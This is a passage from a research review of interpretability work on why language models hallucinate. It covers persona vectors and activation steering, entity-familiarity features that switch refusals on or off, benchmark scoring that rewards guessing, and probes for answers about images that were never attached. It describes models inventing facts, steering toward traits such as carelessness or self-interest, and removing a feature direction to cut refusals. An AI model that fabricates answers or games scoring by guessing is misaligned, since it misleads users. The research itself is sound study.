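*v*ₗ = *ā*ₗ(*Y*⁺) − *ā*ₗ(*Y*⁻)

where *Y*⁺ is the set of replies that show the trait, *Y*⁻ is the other set, and *ā*ₗ is the average activation. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the average is (3, 1) for hallucinating replies and (1, 2) for the others, the vector is (2, −1).

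Researchers can then score a new prompt before the model has written anything. They take the activation *a* at the prompt's last token and calculate how far it extends in the direction of the vector:

score = (*a* · *v*) ÷ ‖*v*‖

In the example, a prompt with the activation (2, 0.5) scores about 1.6 and one with (1, 3) scores about −0.4, so the vector predicts more hallucination from the first.

A score like this gives only correlational evidence. To test for a causal effect, researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of the vector, *αv*, to its activations while it writes. Feng and colleagues did this for ten personality traits and had GPT-4.1-mini rate each trait in the replies from 0 to 100.

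| Trait | No steering | *α* = 1 | *α* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Outgoing | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Dependable | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Self-interested | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

Subtracting a vector generally had the opposite effect. With *α* = −1, the rating for "outgoing" fell to 23.2. Self-interest barely responded to steering, which Feng and colleagues attribute to safety training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) suggests that subtracting vectors could also correct unwanted traits that a model picks up in later training.

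Hallucination wasn't one of the ten traits, so these numbers don't measure how strongly it responds. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a similarly built hallucination vector to elicit the behaviour.

### Open requests for hallucination

In *Steering at the Source*, all the prompts meant to elicit hallucination begin "You are a Hallucination assistant." The resulting hallucination vector captures the difference between a model told to hallucinate and one told to be helpful. That makes it relevant to the permission explanation, but "You are a distinguished historian" doesn't ask the model to hallucinate and may change the activations in some other way.

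*Estimating Tail Risks* compares its hallucination prompt with an ordinary instruction to be helpful, which is a plainer baseline than an instruction to tell the truth.

Persona vectors can also come from milder prompts. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* uses instructions such as "Respond like a strategic planner." Researchers could build a historian vector in the same way and check whether it points in a similar direction to the hallucination vector. A better test would be to subtract the hallucination vector while the model plays a historian. If this removed the extra inventions but kept the correct answers, it would be good evidence that the persona works through the same internal change. Researchers could try several strengths, as *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) does for 53 traits, since subtracting too much could damage the answers in general.

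Persona vectors could also help to test imitation. A base model has been trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions, so obedience is a less likely explanation for what it writes. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) adapts the method to base models by replacing the system prompt with a description of a character. One description begins "Alex operates with intent to cause harm", and the model is then asked what Alex would do in some situation. The same approach could compare a character who embellishes stories with one who keeps to the facts. If the first character's answers contained more inventions, imitation would be the most likely cause. The Alex example concerns harm, however, so it provides a way to test the imitation explanation but doesn't yet support it.

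### Warning users about their own prompts

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) used persona vectors to warn people about chatbots they were designing. Their interface scores a user's system prompt on eight traits, including hallucination, and shows the scores in a circular chart before the conversation begins. The chatbot runs on Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model.

To check the scores, Karny and colleagues had Claude Haiku write 25 system prompts for each trait, five at each of five levels of intensity. The intended levels accounted for 73% to 90% of the variation in scores (*R*²) for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, but only 34% for hallucination. They suggest that hallucination is hard to elicit consistently and that refusals may have left fewer usable examples.

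Even 0.34 may be slightly too high, because the same prompts were used to choose which layer to read. The check also didn't look for false statements in the chatbot's replies, so a high *R*² would have shown only that the scores follow the wording of a prompt, not that they predict how much the chatbot invents.

They also noticed that shorter prompts got more extreme scores than longer ones with equivalent content, so a framing study using these scores would need a control prompt of the same length.

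Eighty people then designed a companion for emotional support and had ten minutes to talk to and adjust it. The 42 who saw the chart wrote an average of 1.64 different prompts, compared with 1.58 in the control group, and the two groups' final chatbots had similar trait scores. The people who saw the chart also felt no better able to predict unintended behaviour.

They did trust their chatbots more, with an average rating of 5.60 out of 7 compared with 5.13. The evidence is weak because the *p*-value was 0.042 and the study made many comparisons. If the effect is real, it is partly unwelcome, because a warning should make people more careful when the risk is high, and this one may have reassured them without leading them to change anything.

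Participants also expected their chatbots to be more factual than the persona scores indicated. Karny and colleagues treat those scores as the chatbots' actual behaviour and conclude that people misjudge the effects of their prompts. But the scores are least reliable for hallucination, so the mismatch there could just as easily come from an error in the vector.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

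The best causal evidence comes from Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?* They asked two Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they left out the cases in between.

They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature was active on Michael Jordan and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

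Next, they changed these features in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and asked it 100 questions about unknown names in each category.

| Change to the model | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|
| Strengthen the "unknown" feature | Almost 100% refusals in every category |
| Strengthen the "known" feature | Slightly fewer refusals |
| Remove the "unknown" direction from the weights | Far fewer refusals |

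The researchers also strengthened randomly chosen features for comparison. In individual examples, strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss.

Attention heads, which move information between tokens, are part of the explanation. Some of them carry facts from a name to the end of the question, where the answer begins. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made these heads attend less to the name, and strengthening the "known" feature made them attend more.

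Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, and the same features affected refusals in the chat model. This suggests that training a model to decline questions uses a familiarity signal the model already had.

The interventions were about twice the usual size of the activations, and their effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The main test was a search for typical refusal phrases and didn't count false answers. But for names where the model had got every fact wrong, most of the answers that replaced refusals were probably invented.

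A familiar name can also lead a model to make up an answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features associated with being unable to answer seem to be active by default, and recognizing a name suppresses them. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Recognizing his name was apparently enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model couldn't give a correct answer. Weakening the features for familiar names eventually made the model refuse. A question about Shakespeare's work in 1587 might cause the same problem, because his name is very familiar but the answer is unknown.

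Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature in an earlier Gemma chat model that differed between correct and wrong answers. Given one correct and one wrong answer, the feature could be used to tell which was which about 73% of the time. It also responded to text such as a news report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. They didn't alter this feature, so they showed only that it correlates with errors.

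Researchers could test a framing fairly simply by asking a model about the same unknown names with and without a historian's role, then measuring how strongly the "unknown" feature activates and how often the model refuses. If the feature weakened, the role would be making the names register as more familiar. If the feature stayed the same but refusals fell, the role would be acting at a later stage. The later stage seems somewhat more likely, because *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* found that prompted personas left a model's internal separation of true and false statements mostly intact.

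### Why models learn to guess

Language models may be poor at abstaining even without a special framing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that next-word training makes some errors unavoidable, especially on facts that appear only rarely in the data, and that later training fails to remove them because most tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than abstaining earns. OpenAI's *why language models hallucinate* gives the example of a chatbot that confidently produced three different titles for Kalai's doctoral thesis, all wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues propose changing how existing benchmarks score uncertain answers. With a penalty of 1 point for an error, guessing raises the expected score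 only if the chance of being right is above 50%, and with a penalty of 3 points, only if it is above 75%. *Nature* published the latest version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), in April 2026. Vempala, in the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describes the work he co-wrote as "entirely theoretical", so it isn't experimental evidence about any particular model. The argument also applies to plain prompts, so it doesn't by itself explain why a persona would make guessing more common.

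### Probes for unused images

Models often describe images that nobody attached, possibly because the question presupposes an image and they represent it as present. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) come close to testing this. They attach a real image and test whether the model's activations reveal that it would have given much the same answer without one, but they don't look for internal signs that an image is absent.

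The researchers ran each question with and without its image. They labelled the reply given with the image "mirage-like" if both replies gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model said it couldn't answer when the image was missing. They also had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times, so that they could pair replies that had different labels but were about the same image.

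They then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the label from activations. The table gives the probes' accuracy on the residual stream after training on these pairs. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Model | What the classifier used | VQA-RAD (radiology) | MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | MedXpertQA (medicine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B | Words of the reply | 61.9% | 57.7% | 66.7% |
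| Ovis2.5-2B | Activations with the image | 75.0% | 65.0% | 68.0% |
| Ovis2.5-2B | Change in activations when the image is added | 97.4% | 90.8% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Words of the reply | 59.1% | 54.8% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Activations with the image | 72.0% | 57.8% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Change in activations when the image is added | 96.0% | 79.4% | 76.2% |

The activations with the image contain some information about the label, though the probes were right only 57% to 68% of the time on two of the three benchmarks. With Ovis on MedXpertQA, the probe beat the classifier that used only the words by just over a point.

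The scores above 90% are less impressive than they look because those probes also used activations from the run without the image, and the label depends on what the model wrote in that run. If the activations cover a reply such as "I can't see an image", the probe may simply be detecting that reply. Such a probe could still be a useful check in software that can run every question twice, but it wouldn't show that the model's activations contain the warning signal while the image is attached.

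Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from clues in the text, and in the other, it constructs a false image internally. They point out that 98% of the mirage-like radiology questions appear to need an image, compared with 58% in MMMU-Pro and 50% in MedXpertQA. But 99% of the non-mirage-like radiology questions also appear to need one, so the 98% reflects the benchmark more than the mirages. They present the two kinds as a hypothesis and acknowledge that their central claim is correlational.

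Researchers could test the presupposition explanation causally by asking a model the same questions with and without images and looking for a direction in its activations that separates the two cases. They could then steer the model along that direction while asking about a missing X-ray. The explanation would gain causal support if steering towards "no image" made the model ask for the X-ray and steering the other way made it report a fracture. Evidence of this kind already exists for familiar names.
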